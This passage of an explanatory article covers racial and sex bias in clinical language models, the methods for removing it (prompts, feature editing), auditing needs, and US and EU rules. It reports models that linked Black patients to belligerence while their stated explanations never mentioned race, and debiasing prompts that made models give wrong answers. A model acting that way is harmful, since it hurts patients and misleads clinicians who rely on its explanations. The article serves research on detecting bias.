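The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores. The researchers suspect that DiffAware depends more on the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

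They then gave three of the larger models four published debiasing instructions, one of which falsely states that the law forbids the model to consider any protected characteristic. The instructions lowered DiffAware on almost every benchmark, most of all on those about values. On the factual benchmarks, the instructions made models change correct answers to wrong ones. For example, a model that had answered correctly that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

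Instructions that encouraged the models to notice differences had the opposite effect, raising DiffAware and lowering CtxtAware. A general instruction can make a model distinguish more or less often, but it doesn't specify when the model should. A hospital could write more specific instructions, such as "use the patient's sex to interpret haemoglobin", but it would need the same list of tasks as before.

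None of the eight benchmarks covers medical reasons for treating groups differently, and newer models may do better. The factual results still apply to medicine in one respect, because they show that an instruction meant to prevent prejudice can make a model get questions wrong that it had answered correctly.

### Editing the features inside a model

Instructions leave the model's associations in place. If researchers could find the part of a model that represents race, they might be able to switch it off for some tasks and leave it on for others.

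Sex seems to be an easier target than race. When Ahsan and colleagues changed the sex of OLMo's invented patients, they measured each attempt with a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model writes "Male" before the change, and p* is the probability afterwards. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.81, the score is 0.8, because the change closed 80% of the gap between 0.05 and 1. The scores for sex were highest in a single middle layer, while those for race were more spread out across layers.

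The same technique can show whether a model's answer about a masked record changes when its internal representation of the patient is set to male. Ahsan and colleagues replaced words such as "she" with "patient" in hospital summaries of 1,000 women with anxiety. They then inserted OLMo's internal numbers for "male" or "female" and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The inserted gender influenced the answers. For one patient, OLMo listed alcohol withdrawal and an eviction as signs of risk when the inserted gender was female, but reported no direct indication of risk when it was male. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so part of the effect may reflect a real difference.

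Ahsan and Wallace looked for race with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea. The researchers used two Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Run discharge summaries from MIMIC-III through the model and record the highest activity of each of about 16,000 features in each note.
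2. Train a simple classifier to predict from these values whether the patient is Black or white, and pick the feature that counts most.
3. Read the passages in which that feature is most active.
4. Set the feature to zero and see how the model's answers change.

In both models, the most predictive feature responded to mentions of African American identity. Used alone, it separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race.

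That figure makes the result look more surprising than it is, because the mentions may be concentrated in Black patients' notes. If one patient in ten were Black and every mention concerned a Black patient, 43% of Black patients' notes would state their race. A feature that responded only to those mentions would then have an AUC of about 0.72.

The passages are better evidence that the feature does more than detect a word. It was active on conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, but also on "cocaine", "incarceration", gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. A developer who read only the model's written answers would probably not have found this.

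Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affects those answers by turning it up while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked each model to state the patient's race and to judge whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

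Turning up this feature may have changed more than the patient's race, although the researchers describe it as changing only that. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and police altercations, so turning it up may have added the idea of violence directly. In the larger model, "yes" answers rose by 80 points while only 78% of the answers described the patient as Black, so the model labeled at least a few patients "belligerent" without describing them as Black. Either way, the model links race and violence closely enough to store them in one feature, and its explanations did not reveal that link.

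Switching the feature off worked fairly well when the models invented patients. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition (model) | No change | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

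Ahsan and Wallace put the average reduction at about 30%, but it works out to 34 percentage points from their figures. The remaining shares are far too high. By the earlier calculation, a group that makes up 12% of the population and has three times everyone else's risk accounts for only 29% of patients.

The method did much less for real notes. The researchers inserted "African-American" or "white" into each case and asked the model a yes-or-no question. For three conditions, they asked whether the patient was at risk, and for 100 written pain cases, whether the patient should get pain relief. They then subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes". The scores are logarithmic, so if this difference is x higher for one version of a case than for the other, the odds of "yes" are e^x times as high. The table converts their averages into odds.

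| Question (model) | Odds of "yes" for the Black version, relative to the white version | After switching off the race features |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 1.16 | No change |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Pain relief (2B) | 1.19 | No change |
| Pain relief (9B) | 0.82 | No change |

Ahsan and Wallace switched off seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. Doing so in five layers at once didn't help. They suggest that race is mixed up with clinical concepts when a model reads a complicated note. If so, a developer can't switch off the racial information tied to "high blood pressure in pregnancy" without also losing some clinical information.

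A one-sentence instruction reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. The instruction worked better than the more sophisticated method on real notes, but worse on invented patients.

Masking would have done better than either, because the two versions of each case differed only in the inserted word. Feature editing would be most useful against the clues that masking leaves behind, but the tests on real notes didn't measure its effect on those clues. Both models are small, and the notes come from one hospital. For now, sparse autoencoders look more useful for finding a suspicious association than for removing it.

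### Why auditing needs the deleted labels

Whichever method a hospital chooses, it has to check the results for each group, so it needs to know which group each patient belongs to. Suppose a model misses 15% of ill patients in a minority and 5% of other ill patients. If the minority makes up 12% of ill patients, the overall miss rate is 6.2%. A hospital with no demographic records will see only that overall figure and may conclude that the model is working well.

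Guessing the missing labels from names or addresses hides much of the gap in miss rates between groups. If the guesses are right for 80% of each group, only about 35% of the patients whom the software assigns to the minority will belong to it. The hospital would measure miss rates of 8.5% and 5.3%, a gap of 3.2 points instead of the actual 10. This assumes that the guessing errors are unrelated to the model's errors, which may not be true, since both can depend on how a note is written.

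Even with correct labels, a hospital may have too few patients to measure a gap between groups reliably. If a model catches 90% of ill patients in one group and 80% in another, and the hospital has 100 ill patients from each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the hospital could barely tell the gap from chance. Recorded race is also often wrong, because hospitals use different categories and staff sometimes record it based on the patient's appearance.

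The selective methods need demographic labels at earlier stages too. A developer can't tell whether deprivation has replaced race in a model without testing what race still adds to its predictions. Ahsan and Wallace found their race feature only because the hospital had recorded patients' race separately from the notes.

A hospital that trains a model on edited notes can still audit it if the hospital deletes "Black" from the text but keeps the patient's race in a separate table that the model never receives. A developer who edits a pretraining corpus can also keep the original, but most of that text isn't linked to any patient whose health the developer could check. An audit of the finished model therefore depends on hospitals that still have labelled records.

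### Rules in the United States

According to Were (2025), a growing number of recommendations call for removing race from health AI models. The main American rule on the subject, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, doesn't require this. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. According to the Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, a 2024 regulation extended the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, including AI, and hospitals must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use them.

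The duty to identify risks covers tools whose inputs measure a protected trait. Hospitals must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, but they may keep the inputs. This gives hospitals a questionable incentive to remove race from a tool, because the duty to look for racial discrimination in it may then no longer apply, even if its results are still unequal. The cost-based program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no race input, so that duty would not have applied to it, although the general ban on discrimination would have.

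In October 2025, a federal court cancelled the parts of the regulation that counted discrimination by gender identity as sex discrimination, according to a notice the US health department issued the following June (HHS, 2026). The provision on decision tools is not on the list of cancelled provisions (Federal Register, 2026), so the ruling left it in place.

The government has more sharply narrowed its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any federally funded programme. Until July 2026, HHS regulations also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more than others. HHS ended that liability, arguing that it went beyond the law and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence when it investigates whether discrimination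 was intentional.

LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. They depended on government enforcement, so the HHS change leaves them "effectively without recourse" under that law. NHeLP, an American health law advocacy group, warned that a similar change at the Justice Department would make discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify, prevent and remedy.

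The change applies only to Title VI, so it doesn't repeal the rule on decision tools. But because Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, lawyers can dispute whether a tool with unequal effects but no discriminatory purpose violates either law.

The change also alters the legal risks of race-blind and race-aware models. A race-blind program that enrols too few Black patients is now harder to challenge under Title VI, because nobody intended the result. A race-aware model uses race openly, even if the purpose is to make predictions more accurate for Black patients. The health department also deleted a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore recommend removing race from a model even where the evidence favours keeping it.

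The health department is also making it easier for medical records software to win federal certification. A rule issued in October 2026 cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Officials significantly scaled back the changes they had proposed in December 2025 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

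As federal requirements shrink, more depends on the hospitals that buy the software. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to set up oversight before they deploy a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. The article includes a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for retaining race or ancestry as a model variable.

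Criteria for retention suit the evidence better than a general rule for or against using race, because they let a hospital decide tool by tool. It also makes sense to consider race and ancestry separately, since a gene variant linked to descent may justify including ancestry but not race. The contract clauses matter because a hospital can't apply the criteria unless the vendor discloses what the model uses. Runquist acknowledges that there is more evidence of bias against Black patients than against other groups, so a hospital will often have to decide with little data.

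*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* recommends that organisations explicitly identify fairness problems and trade-offs. A hospital using the bowel cancer model that Khor and colleagues tested would have to state that adding race shifted missed recurrences from minority patients to white patients without reducing the total. Few vendors are likely to volunteer such a statement, so hospitals have good reason to require it in the contract.

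### Rules in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, aims to prevent organisations from misusing sensitive data. It forbids the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies. Sex and age are not specially protected, so a developer can audit a model for differences between men and women more easily than between ethnic groups.

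The EU AI Act of 2024 makes room for audits by ethnicity. It classes many medical AI systems as high-risk, including those for emergency triage and those built into medical devices that need outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. As passed in 2024, the Act lets them use specially protected data to detect and correct such biases, but only where this is strictly necessary and they meet several conditions:

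- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes, and controls who has access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives it.
- The developer records why the data was necessary.
- The developer deletes it after correcting the bias or when the agreed storage period ends, whichever comes first.

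Synthetic data will rarely be enough for a medical audit. A developer can run counterfactual tests on invented patients, but those patients have no real outcomes. To find out whether a model misses more disease in one ethnic group, the developer needs data from real patients in that group with confirmed diagnoses.

The original permission applies to developers of high-risk systems, but not to the hospitals that use them or to developers of general language models that doctors consult, though these organisations might also want to run such an audit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would extend the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI. The proposal would also postpone the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

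Under the Act's conditions, the audit comes before the deletion. A developer who removes ethnicity from patient records at the start would have to collect it again from the same patients, under the same restrictions, to do the audit.
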